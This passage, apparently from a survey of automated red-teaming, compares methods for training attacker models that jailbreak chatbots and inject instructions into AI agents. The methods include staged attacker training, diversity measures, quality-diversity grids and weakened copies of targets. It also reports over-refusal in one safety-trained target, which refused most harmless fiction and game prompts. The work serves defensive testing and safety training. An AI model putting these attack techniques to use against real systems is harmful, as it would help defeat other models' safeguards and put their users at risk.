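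The target's training has two parts. The first uses GRPO on about 800 plain requests that the target already refuses and about 800 rewrites that got past it. Any refusal scores at least 0.55 and compliance scores zero, with a bonus for refusals that give reasons or point the user towards something safe. GRPO learns from differences within a group of answers, so if the target complies with a rewrite in all six answers, they all score zero and it learns nothing from them. After this part, the target refused only 48% of the rewrites.

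Markasserithodi and colleagues then sample many answers to each rewrite, select the best refusal, and fine-tune the target on it. If the target never refuses a rewrite, another model supplies the refusal. The data also include refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. They describe this mix both as three equal parts and as one harmless example for every harmful one. These descriptions contradict each other, and the proportion could affect how often the target refuses harmless prompts.

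### What three rounds did for the target

None of the five attack methods in the final test appeared in the target's training. In PAIR, a language model revises its prompt after seeing the target's answers, and TAP does something similar with a branching search. PAP uses persuasion techniques, and the other two are AutoDAN and translation into little-used languages. StrongREJECT scores a refusal 0 and a specific, convincing harmful answer up to 1. The table averages the scores over two sets of 100 harmful prompts.

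| Attack | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean of all five | 0.479 | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.115 |

The mean fell by 43.2% after one round and by 76.0% after three. More than half of the total improvement came in the first round, much as in MART. Translation, which had little success at first, instead became slightly more effective, probably because the training did not protect the target in other languages.

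PAIR remained the most effective attack. Markasserithodi and colleagues tested the round 1 target on stored PAIR prompts from a public collection, and none worked. But PAIR still scored 0.51 when it could respond to this target, so a test on stored attacks alone would have made the target look much safer than it was.

The attacker avoided refusals more often over the three rounds, with its success rate rising from 51% to 76%, but the answers it drew unexpectedly became less convincing, falling from 4.79 to 2.38 on a five-point scale. Markasserithodi and colleagues take this as a sign that the target had become harder to exploit. The later rounds may also have trained the target on attacks that were better at preventing refusals but less dangerous, which falls somewhat short of the escalation the method is named for.

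CHASE used the same procedure in each round, with no planned increase in difficulty. It also didn't include a comparison with a single round that had three times the rewrites and training. It is good evidence that repeated rounds can improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks, but it doesn't show that the target needed an attacker that kept adapting.

In the main ablation, which tests the choice of attacks, Markasserithodi and colleagues trained another target in the same way on successful PAIR attacks. Its mean score fell by 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for the CHASE target after one round. This comparison favors the PAIR-trained target because the test also included PAIR. With PAIR excluded from the test, the reductions come to about 9% for the PAIR-trained target and 51% for the CHASE target.

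This large difference supports using a learned attacker instead of a single fixed method. But Markasserithodi and colleagues go further and credit the attacker's freedom from templates. They wanted to rule out the simpler explanation that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would have worked as well. The ablation can't rule this out, because PAIR attacks come from only one method. A fairer comparison would train a target on a mixture of PAIR, TAP and persuasion attacks, then test it on others.

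### The price in harmless requests

The paper's abstract reports a false-refusal rate of 0%, measured on 100 ordinary instructions. On the 250 harmless XSTest prompts, the CHASE target complied with only 44.4%. It answered 96% of questions about public figures' privacy and 76% of requests for definitions, but only 16% of questions about fictional characters' privacy and 8% of harmless requests set in contexts such as games or stories. Its score on MT-Bench, a general test of chat models, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities.

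Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that these refusals make sense, since many real attacks use fiction and role-play. Their attacker had settled on such disguises too, and the target seems to have learned to refuse the framing regardless of what the user wanted. That may be acceptable for some products, but it would be a serious problem for a publisher whose chatbot discusses crime novels.

These figures describe the target after round 1. Markasserithodi and colleagues report no measure of over-refusal or general ability for rounds 2 and 3, when the attack scores fell much further. Some of the later improvement could have come from the target refusing harmless requests even more often, so the 43.2% reduction, whose side effects are known, is the safer figure to quote.

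### Planning the strategies or letting the attacker learn them

A developer could also write the sequence of strategies in advance. The publisher might start with direct questions, move on to coursework once fewer than 5% of those succeed, and then try fiction. This works best when the developer already knows which attacks the target must withstand. A learned attacker can miss attacks that are common among real users if its reward or starting model makes them unlikely. CHASE's results on translation show that such a gap can persist through three rounds. A fixed sequence also helps compare successive versions of a product, because every version faces the same tests.

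Planning the sequence is less suitable when nobody knows which strategies are hard. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks rank differently from one model to another, so a sequence that gets harder for one target may get easier for the next. The developer would also have to keep retesting the strategies as training changed the target. A learned attacker adjusts without this retesting and may find disguises that nobody thought to list.

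A learned attacker can also settle on too few kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained their attacker by GRPO, with a staged curriculum, and it still lost variety, so adding stages doesn't guarantee a varied attacker. Markasserithodi and colleagues tested their target on a good range of attacks but did not report how varied their own attacker's prompts remained. The pattern of refusals on XSTest suggests that fictional framings had come to dominate those prompts.

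The two approaches can be combined. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps adding new attack methods and uses a memory to guide its choice among them. A simpler version would reserve part of each round's attempts for a fixed list of known strategies and leave the rest to the learned attacker. If the list included questions in Zulu, the publisher could be sure that every version of the chatbot had been tested on them, even if the learned attacker had long since switched to prompts involving film students because they worked more often.

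## Widening the range of risks between stages

Whether the attacker poses as a film student or as a reader writing in Zulu, it is trying to get the murderer's name. But the publisher's chatbot could also give out a customer's address or insult someone, and an attacker that only gets better at disguising questions about the plot may never test for either. Attackers that learn from their own successes tend to narrow their range over time, so a developer who wants to test a wider range of risks has to build that into the pipeline.

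### Why attackers settle on a few kinds of harm

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) gives two reasons for the narrowing. Reinforcement learning favors the prompts that work best, so the attacker writes them more and more often. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a prompt is new. If requests for the last chapter work 90% of the time, the publisher's attacker gets as much reward for its thousandth request as for its first, and usually less for trying to get a customer's address.

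Many of these attackers also pay a penalty for drifting too far from the language model they started as, which keeps their prompts readable. With this penalty, the ideal attacker would write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where p₀(x) is the starting model's probability of writing x, r(x) is the expected reward from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Such an attacker would cover every kind of harm that earns a high reward. A real one learns only from prompts it has tried, and most of those resemble whatever it found first. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) recounts an early case from 2022, in which Perez and colleagues used this penalty and 78% of the attacker's prompts still contained the same word at one setting.

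*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that attackers rewarded directly for novelty either collapsed in the same way or failed to find effective attacks. The paper instead proposes a GFlowNet, a training method that aims for the ideal distribution described above rather than the highest reward. But *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports that GFlowNets are notoriously unstable to train, and that the noisy rewards in red-teaming make them collapse faster. When Yun and colleagues trained a GFlowNet attacker against a small Qwen model, nearly all the sample prompts they published were ways of asking where somebody lives.

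### Varied wording can hide a narrow attacker

Developers often measure variety with embeddings. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning, and the average distance between the lists is the diversity score. This score can overstate the variety of risks. Questions about a neighbor's address, a tourist's hotel room and a friend's whereabouts use different words and describe different situations, so their lists can be fairly far apart, but the questions all pose the same kind of risk.

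Yun and colleagues propose *categorical distance* instead. Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's safety classifier, assigns each prompt to one of 11 hazard categories or marks it as harmless. Two prompts in the same category are at distance 0 and two in different categories are at distance 1. The average is therefore the chance that two prompts picked at random belong to different categories. If a share qₖ of the prompts falls in category k, this is approximately

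1 − Σ qₖ².

If 90% of the publisher's attack prompts ask about the plot and 10% ask for addresses, the score is only 0.18, however inventive the wording. Six equally common categories would give 0.83. The attackers that looked varied in their embeddings were much narrower by this measure. However, the measure is flawed because it counts "harmless" as a category, so an attacker can raise its score by mixing in harmless prompts.

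Categorical distance also doesn't capture how an attack works. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. They argue that an attacker rewarded for varied text can earn that reward by rewording a single strategy, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. In their experiment with Qwen3-4B, one attacker succeeded 68.75% of the time during training and another only 33.39%. They then trained a separate agent on the attacks each attacker had found. Under the strongest of three unseen attacks, the agent trained on the more successful attacker's attacks failed 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other agent. They attribute this partly to repetition, although the two attackers also differed in other ways. Their own method gives extra reward for a successful attack that earlier strategies can't account for.

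### Active Attacks: patch the target and start again

Instead of rewarding variety, Yun and colleagues make the attacker's favorite prompts stop working. Their method, Active Attacks, goes like this:

1. The attacker, a GFlowNet built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, writes short prompts of at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. The target answers in at most 30 tokens, and Llama Guard 2 estimates the probability that the answer is harmful. This probability is the reward.
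3. The pipeline saves every prompt whose reward passes a threshold.
4. After 1,000 training steps, the target writes a refusal for each saved prompt, under an instruction to refuse, and trains on these pairs.
5. The attacker goes back to its starting weights, and the pipeline clears the memory of past attempts from which it was learning.
6. The cycle repeats until the attackers have had 5,000 steps in total.
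7. A final attacker learns to imitate the pooled successes from every cycle. The target trains on 1,024 of its prompts, again paired with refusals.

This makes five attackers, with four patches applied between them, which is probably why the main text refers to five rounds and the appendix to four rounds of safety fine-tuning.

The formula for the ideal attacker shows why a patch in step 4 can have such a large effect. Yun and colleagues set β to 0.1. Suppose that a request for the last chapter has an expected reward of 0.9, a request for a customer's address has 0.4, and the starting model is equally likely to write either. The ideal attacker would then write the chapter request about 150 times as often as the address request, since exp(0.5/0.1) ≈ 148. If the patch lowers the chapter request's reward to 0.05, the attacker should write the address request about 33 times as often as the chapter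 request, even if no one has specified addresses as a category.

Step 5 includes a reset because an attacker that has specialized in the last chapter may keep trying to elicit it after the reward is gone. Clearing the memory also removes rewards measured on the target before the patch. The pooling in step 7 should keep the final target from training mostly on what the last attacker found.

### Results and how much they vary

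Yun and colleagues tested four targets with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They report the *defense rate*, the share of attack prompts that did not produce a harmful answer. The table averages this rate over the four targets and compares training on prompts from an ordinary GFlowNet, whose target never changed, with training on prompts from Active Attacks. REINFORCE and PPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. All the attackers trained by reinforcement learning had the same number of scored attempts.

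| Source of the test attacks | Untrained target | Trained on GFlowNet prompts | Trained on Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker shown five examples | 98.08% | 99.65% | 99.83% |
| Attacker fine-tuned on known prompts | 98.45% | 99.65% | 99.83% |
| REINFORCE | 7.85% | 93.39% | 100.00% |
| PPO with a novelty reward | 18.48% | 83.56% | 99.28% |
| GFlowNet | 3.45% | 97.89% | 99.76% |
| Active Attacks | 11.25% | 71.86% | 99.56% |
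| Average | 39.59% | 91.00% | 99.71% |

The first two rows are not very informative, because the targets already blocked about 98% of those attacks without extra training. The fairest comparison uses the rows for REINFORCE and PPO, since neither training set came from those attackers. Across these two rows, the defense rate averaged 88.5% after training on the GFlowNet prompts and 99.6% after training on the Active Attacks prompts.

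The paper's abstract reports an improvement in "cross-attack success rates" from 0.07% to 31.28%. These figures compare two attackers on a single target, Qwen2.5-1.5B, not one attacker before and after a change. Active Attacks succeeded with 31.28% of its prompts against the version trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet succeeded with 0.07% against the version trained on Active Attacks prompts. Across all four targets, the rates are 28.14% and 0.24%, so the ratio between them falls from more than 400 to about 117. Because a handful of prompts can greatly change a ratio whose denominator is this close to zero, the difference of about 28 percentage points is more informative.

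Yun and colleagues ran everything with three random seeds, and the baseline results varied widely. The 31.28% has a standard deviation of about 26 points. On Gemma 3 4B, the GFlowNet-trained target blocked 66.67% of the PPO attacks with a standard deviation of 47.14, which is what two runs at 100% and one at 0% would give. The average defense rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B had a standard deviation of 11.53 points with GFlowNet prompts and 0.60 with Active Attacks. The smaller spread is itself a practical advantage, since a developer who runs the pipeline only once can't average out a bad run.

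Against Qwen2.5-1.5B, Active Attacks found prompts in 6 of the 11 hazard categories, while the published samples from each of the other reinforcement-learning attackers fell into one. The five categories it missed included self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Examples of both appeared when Yun and colleagues changed the target or the classifier, so their absence didn't mean that every target was safe in those categories. The variety of attacks stopped growing after about five rounds. The patches added 1 hour 18 minutes, or 5.76%, to a training run of 22 and a half hours.

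### Hard to find or hard to block

The table suggests that Active Attacks mainly discovered more attacks, which were hard to find but not especially hard to block. Before any training, the targets blocked only 11.25% of the Active Attacks prompts, compared with 3.45% of the GFlowNet prompts, so most of the additional attacks already worked on the original target. This is a more limited effect than the curriculum from easy attacks to hard ones that Yun and colleagues describe.

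The transfer experiment fits the same explanation. Yun and colleagues collected prompts against Qwen2.5-1.5B, then used the finished collection to train nine models that had not been part of the search, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Their defense rates ranged from 97.5% to 99.4%, compared with 56.2% to 99.7% when they were trained on prompts from the ordinary GFlowNet. The ordinary GFlowNet did slightly better on one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

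It is less clear which part of the method produces the gain. Active Attacks patches the target and also restarts the attacker, but the experiments don't include a run that restarts the attacker against an unchanged target, so the restarts could account for part of the gain. If different runs of the same attacker settle on different harms by chance, five short runs will cover more harms than one long run. The large variation between seeds makes this quite plausible.

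The comparison with a fixed target supports changing the target during the search. It doesn't test planned escalation, because nobody chose the order of the harms in advance.

### Mild questions and a missing test

The test attacks were all short, and all came from the methods under comparison rather than from outside methods such as PAIR or from people trying to break the model. The 99.71% defense rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would resist long or well-disguised attacks.

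Many of the prompts are also mild. The published examples include questions about the standard treatment for tetanus, Spanish law on assault, and how to keep other people off your network. Llama Guard 2, which supplied the attacker's reward, the final test scores and the categories, classified all three as specialized advice. The "6 of 11" therefore counts some questions that a doctor or lawyer would readily answer.

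Yun and colleagues also tried another classifier, HarmAug-Guard, and Active Attacks again outperformed the GFlowNet. But the result is hard to interpret, because the reported success rate, 87.35% with a standard deviation of 0.15, is identical to the one in a separate table for the default setup. One of the two may be a copying error.

As Yun and colleagues describe it, the final training data pairs every attack prompt with a refusal and includes no helpful answers to harmless questions. This makes over-refusal a serious possibility, but the paper doesn't test for it, even in the appendix. They found no meaningful loss on six general benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, but most of these are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model could keep its score on all six and still refuse harmless questions, such as a nurse asking how to treat tetanus.

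### Filling a grid of harms and attack styles

A developer can also choose the categories in advance. The publisher might draw a grid with spoilers, addresses and insults as the rows and direct questions, coursework and fiction as the columns, then look for the best attack in each of the nine cells. This method is called *quality-diversity search*, and it keeps many good solutions that differ in chosen ways instead of a single best one. Most of these grids use an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which stores the best solution found so far for each cell.

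Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought the approach to language models with a grid of 10 risk categories and 10 attack styles. Each step of their search works as follows:

1. The search picks a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell to fill, favoring cells where the current attack is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, changing the risk category first and the attack style afterwards.
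3. A filter discards the new prompt if its wording is too close to the old one.
4. The target answers, and a judge compares the answer with the one drawn by the cell's current prompt.
5. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

Moving prompts between cells helped the search, since a trick that works for spoilers may need only small changes to work for addresses. The search did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues kept each prompt in its own cell or made the search start from scratch every time. After 2,000 steps against Llama 2-chat 7B, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked.

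A full grid can still contain repetitive prompts. Without the filter in step 3, the search reused a few strong prompts under different labels. The success rate rose to 99%, but the average overlap in wording between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, where 1 means identical.

It also helps to count combinations of risk category and strategy, not just each separately. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes attacks on AI agents, reports that its first 500 successes covered all of its 9 risk categories and 12 strategies. For one of its two types of attack, though, they covered only a little over 65 of the 108 combinations.

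Samvelyan and colleagues then used their prompts for safety fine-tuning. They filled the grid 15 times, trained Llama 2-chat 7B on 12 of the grids, and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they reran the whole search on the trained model, the rate reached 39%. The training had protected the model much better against prompts from the old search than against a new search. They expected further rounds of searching and training to help, but did not run them.

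A grid's main weakness is that the search can't fill a cell nobody thought to include. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) instead groups prompts by how compatible their text is. This removes the need for a list of categories, but it could again count new wording as a new kind of attack. An adaptive attacker such as Active Attacks also avoids the list, but it depends on the classifier to recognize new harms. Yun and colleagues did not include a grid search among their baselines, so it isn't known which approach finds more with the same number of attempts.

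### Four generations of Gemma

Grids are also useful for tracking how a model's weaknesses change. Mitra argued in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) that a single safety score hides too much, because models have different weak spots. Mitra's later paper, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), applied a grid of attack strategies, text encodings and harm categories to four generations of Google's Gemma models. Its success rates are the share of filled cells whose stored attack produced a harmful answer, averaged over three seeds.

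| Category | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |
| Copyright | 20.4% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Chemical and biological | 13.0% | 7.4% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| All seven categories | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |

Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2, so safety did not improve steadily. All three runs on Gemma 3 had higher success rates than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Harmful requests sent without any search succeeded less often, but Gemma 3 still had the highest rate, at 11.3% compared with about 5% for each of the others. Mitra suggests that adding image input to Gemma 3 may have disrupted its safety training, but Gemma 4 also accepts images, and the models differ in size.

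These figures are quite uncertain. With three runs per model, even a complete separation gives a p-value of 0.10, and Mitra doesn't claim statistical significance. The runs behind some cells of the table differ widely. For copyright on Gemma 4, for example, the rates were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%. The judge was a model with 8 billion parameters, and when a 70-billion-parameter model checked 46 answers that the judge had labeled harmful, it agreed on 34. The paper's first version also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made the rates two to three times as high.

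Attacks from one generation rarely worked on another. When Mitra replayed the stored attacks on the other models, between 1.4% and 7.9% produced harmful answers. Samvelyan and colleagues saw much more transfer, with success rates averaging about half of the original. However, they tested different models than Mitra did and counted a prompt as successful if any of four answers was harmful.

### Dividing effort between weak and old categories

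A developer with a limited number of attempts has to choose which cells to search. Samvelyan and colleagues direct the search to cells where the attacks are still poor, while the ARES pipeline gives more weight to ingredients that have already exposed failures. Favoring poor cells is better for finding where a target is vulnerable, while favoring productive ones collects training data faster but can narrow the search again, which the grid was meant to prevent. A sensible division is to use most search attempts on cells without a good attack and most of the safety fine-tuning on cells where attacks succeed.

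Some cells will stay empty because the target is robust there. Harassment attacks on Gemma succeeded in at most 5.6% of cells in every generation, and a search that kept favoring the weakest cells could waste a large share of its attempts on them. Limiting the attempts per cell in each stage would prevent this.

The developer should also reserve some attempts for every category, including those that looked safe last time. With 1,000 attempts and ten categories, it could spread 300 evenly, 30 to each, and direct the other 700 to the categories that need them most. If none of 30 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate for that kind of attack is probably below 10%. This check is rough, but it would catch a serious regression, which can happen if training the target on new harms weakens its defenses against old ones.

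Most of those 30 attempts should be new attacks, because stored ones can make a target look safer than it is, as the stored PAIR prompts did for CHASE. Attacks developed against the other Gemma generations succeeded only 4.5 to 6.7% of the time on Gemma 3, while attacks from a fresh search succeeded 33.7% of the time. The risk is greatest for categories that seem safe enough to stop testing. Misinformation was among the safest categories in Gemma 1 but one of the largest weaknesses in Gemma 3, so a team that had stopped testing it after Gemma 1 would have missed the change.

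## Choosing training targets the attacker can sometimes beat

An empty cell in a grid of harms and attack styles can mean that the target is robust there, or that the attacker isn't yet good enough to find a working attack. More attempts may not show which. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning improves by learning which of its attempts worked, so it learns nothing while they all fail. One solution is to train it first against an easier target, but the choice of that target matters a great deal.

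### Why training stalls at both extremes

GRPO, the algorithm behind CHASE, favors prompts that score above their group's average. In a group of K prompts for the same case, each earning a reward r of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a prompt's *advantage* is

A = (r − r̄)/σ,

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation.

Suppose the publisher's attacker writes ten prompts to get the murderer's name, and one works. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful prompt has an advantage of 3 and each failed prompt has an advantage of about −0.33. If all ten fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all ten work, even though the attacker is then doing very well. In practice, adding a tiny constant to the standard deviation avoids dividing by zero in these cases.

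In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues call a group *informative* if it contains at least one success and at least one failure. If each attempt on a case succeeds with probability s, the chance of an informative group is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K.

The two subtracted terms are the chances that every attempt fails and that every attempt succeeds. For groups of ten, the formula gives:

| Success rate s | All ten fail | All ten succeed | Informative group |
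|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | almost 0% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 60% | almost 0% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| 0.95 | almost 0% | 60% | 40% |

Larger groups don't solve the problem. At a success rate of 0.001, a group of 100 is informative about 9.5% of the time, but it takes ten times as many attempts as a group of 10, so the attacker doesn't get a larger number of informative groups from the same number of attempts.

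The formula applies to a single case, so a developer has to apply it to each case and then average the results. Averaging the success rates first can be misleading. If the attacker has a 5% success rate on every case, 40% of the groups are informative. But if it always succeeds on one case in twenty and never on the rest, the average success rate is still 5% and no group is informative.

### When successes are rare and when there are none

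In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied the case where successes are rare. Like *Climbing the Hill*, the paper is about *prompt injection*, which means planting instructions in material that a model reads. They found that an attacker trained with ordinary GRPO overfitted to the few prompts that happened to work, and its output became repetitive before it found anything better.

The algorithm, also called PISmith, makes two changes to ordinary GRPO. When few attempts succeed, it gives the attacker a bonus for keeping its choice of words varied. It also multiplies the advantage of successful prompts, by up to about five, so that the many failures don't outweigh them. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injected instructions, an average of 5% of single attempts across 13 benchmarks worked with ordinary GRPO, 9% with only the larger advantages, 57% with only the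 variety bonus, and 87% with both.

Neither change is enough when every attempt fails. Multiplying an advantage of zero still gives zero, and varied prompts may not include one that works. Some training methods discard uninformative groups and sample new cases, but against a strong defense they would discard almost everything. In the PISmith paper, Yin and colleagues concluded that methods based on controlling difficulty didn't suit this problem, because the difficulty depends mainly on the target and can't easily be adjusted. *Climbing the Hill*, published in September 2026 by an overlapping team, adjusts the difficulty by changing the target.

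### A sequence of increasingly robust targets

The experiments use AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out 60 realistic tasks involving shopping, GitHub (a site for sharing code) and daily life. The benchmark has 560 test cases, each pairing a user's task with an injected task that the attacker tries to make the agent perform instead. The attacker is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose only feedback is whether the agent completed the injected task. It trains on the 180 GitHub cases.

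Yin and colleagues choose the targets as follows:

1. They freeze the attacker and test it on the training cases against each candidate target.
2. They pick the most robust candidate against which the attacker succeeds at all. If the final target qualifies, they pick that.
3. They train the attacker against this target, using PISmith.
4. They repeat these steps until the attacker has trained against the final target.

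If the attacker can't beat any of the candidates, the procedure stops, and the developer has to find another intermediate target. Only the target changes between stages, while the training cases, the algorithm and the attacker's instructions stay the same.

The final targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, both from OpenAI. The table shows the results on all 560 cases.

| Training targets, in order | Tested against | Single attempts that worked | Cases beaten within ten attempts |
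|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

These totals include the 180 cases used for training. On the other 380, the full sequence still beat about 93% against Luna and 39% against Terra, so the attacker had learned more than how to beat its training cases.

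The most useful comparison is between the two attackers that each trained on one easier target and then on Luna. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut the result from 87.5% to 1.4%, so ordering targets from weak to strong isn't sufficient. The comparison for Terra is slightly less controlled because the successful attacker had an extra stage, and therefore more training. Yin and colleagues also give a single figure for each sequence and don't indicate how much repeated runs would vary, but chance is very unlikely to explain differences this large.

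GPT-4o-mini seems to have been too easy a target for the attacker to learn anything useful. In the one case examined in detail, the attacker trained against GPT-4o-mini ordered the agent to abandon the user's task, a kind of instruction that robust models are trained to reject. The attacker trained against GPT-5-nano had learned a less confrontational approach. This difference fits the results, though one example can't establish how common it was.

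RL-Hammer, an earlier method, had a similar problem. It trains the attacker against an undefended model and the final target at the same time, so the attacker gets plenty of rewards from the undefended model. It still scored 0% against both Luna and Terra. Rewards from an easy target help only if the attacks that earn them are a step towards attacks on the harder one.

### How much success is enough

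Before the Terra stage, Yin and colleagues tested two frozen attackers against Terra, making ten attempts on each of the 180 GitHub cases. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 times. The attacker that had also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, and at least once on 6.1% of cases. The Terra stage then raised that share of cases to 58.3%.

The figures imply about 34 successes in only 11 cases. If every case had been equally easy, about 31 would have had at least one success. At most 11 of the 180 groups, or about 6%, could have been informative, which is far from the ideal middle of the earlier table. That was still enough for PISmith to learn from.

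Yin and colleagues point out that a result of zero doesn't prove that success is impossible. After 1,800 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. The attacker that went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra finished with a success rate slightly above zero, so it may have occasionally succeeded during training.

The pre-stage test could be stricter without requiring more attempts. Currently, a single lucky success in 1,800 attempts is enough to pass. Yin and colleagues define a minimum share of informative groups but don't set a value for it. A developer who has already made ten attempts per case can count the cases with both successes and failures, which directly estimates how many groups of ten would be informative. This count would also expose a target whose average success rate looks promising only because a few cases always succeed.

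The procedure also has no rule for ending a stage, but the formula suggests one. A target that the attacker beats 95% of the time produces as few informative groups as one it beats 5% of the time. The publisher could therefore repeat the count every few hundred training steps and move to the next target once most groups consist entirely of successes, provided the attacker can already beat that next target sometimes.

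### Reusing an attacker on a new target

An attacker trained on one sequence of targets may not need another sequence to beat new models. Yin and colleagues tested the Terra-trained attacker on six models it had never trained against. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in between 21.8% of cases (Gemini-3.6-flash) and 95.4% (DeepSeek-v4-flash-0731). Its success rate on the newer GPT-6-Luna was 47.3%. Before any training, the attacker scored zero on five of the six models and 0.2% on the other, Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2.

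Further training against Muse-Spark-1.2, without any intermediate targets, raised the attacker's success rate from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta's next version, Muse-Spark-1.3, was supposed to be more resistant to prompt injection. The Terra-trained attacker succeeded less often against it, at 22.0%, but the attacker trained on version 1.2 reached 73.9%. A developer who tested both versions with only the Terra-trained attacker could easily have overestimated the newer model's resistance to an attacker trained on the older one.

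The sequence could probably be extended to GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family. The Terra-trained attacker succeeded on 16.7% of the GitHub cases against Sol, a higher starting rate than the 6.1% that was enough for training against Terra. Yin and colleagues didn't have the budget to run this stage, so how far training would raise the rate is unknown.

### Weakening copies of the target

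If there is no suitable model between the attacker's current level and the final target, a developer can make one by partly undoing the target's safety training. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) make three such copies by fine-tuning the target on 100 harmful questions paired with harmful answers. The weakest copy gets three passes through the data, the next gets two and the strongest gets one. Even the weakest copy needs fewer than 40 updates.

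The attacker, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, first learns from 2,000 examples of attacks. It then practices writing varied prompts that keep to the original request. In the last part of training, it works through 5,000 harmful requests split into three sets, one for each copy of the target, from weakest to strongest. It earns a reward only if its prompt works, with a bonus if the prompt differs from the others in its group. This sequence restores most of the difficulty, but even the strongest copy is weaker than the original target.

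Guo and colleagues report an average success rate of 65.2% on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, compared with 52.3% for the best competing method. The 65.2% figure is for the whole method, including the examples the attacker learned from at the start. To test the effect of the sequence of weakened copies, they trained another attacker directly against the unweakened target. Reward rose steadily for the attacker trained against the copies, but not for the other one.

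This ablation compares rewards from different targets. A weakened copy gives harmful answers more readily, so it would produce higher rewards even for an attacker that had learned nothing. The steady rise is more convincing, especially as the copies were getting harder, but the paper gives only reward curves for this comparison, not both attackers' success rates against the same unweakened model. The ablation also has no attacker trained on just one of the copies throughout, so it can't show whether three steps are better than one.

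### Scoring a weak copy and the real target together

*Auto-RT* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a single weakened copy alongside the real target, with no stages. A prompt that fails on the copy earns 0, one that works only on the copy earns 1, and one that works on both earns 2. Suppose none of the attacker's ten prompts gets the publisher's real chatbot to reveal the murderer's name, but three of them work on the weakened copy. The attacker can then learn from those three, though a prompt that also worked on the real chatbot would earn more.

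The partial credit helps only if the copy has roughly the same weaknesses as the original, plus some others. Too much fine-tuning can damage the copy's general behavior, and its failures are then a poor guide to the target's. Liu and colleagues check for this by trying the same prompts on a series of increasingly weakened copies. A prompt that works on one copy should also work on every weaker one. If it doesn't, they record the first copy where the prompt worked but then failed on a weaker one. The share of prompts recorded for each copy is its *first inverse rate*. They choose the last copy before this rate rises sharply. In tests on six targets with six copies each, this choice gave the best attack results, and weaker copies did not improve them further.

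Auto-RT's ablation is more informative than Jailbreak-R1's because it measures success against the real target. It covers 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning had an average success rate of 21.8%, which rose to 29.2% when the weakened copy of the target was added. Auto-RT also abandons unpromising attempts early, and with both features the average was 38.4%.

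The copy's effect varied greatly between models. It raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B from 0.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 8.2%, but made no real difference on Gemma 2 9B, where the rate was already 44.9%. These results are consistent with the copy mainly helping attackers that rarely succeed. But a lack of rewards can't be the only obstacle, because the copy also did almost nothing on some models where success was less common than on Gemma, such as Llama 3 8B.

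Auto-RT is good evidence that an easier version of the target can help an attacker learn. It doesn't show that the easier versions should get harder in stages, because it uses the same one throughout.

### Which intermediate targets are available

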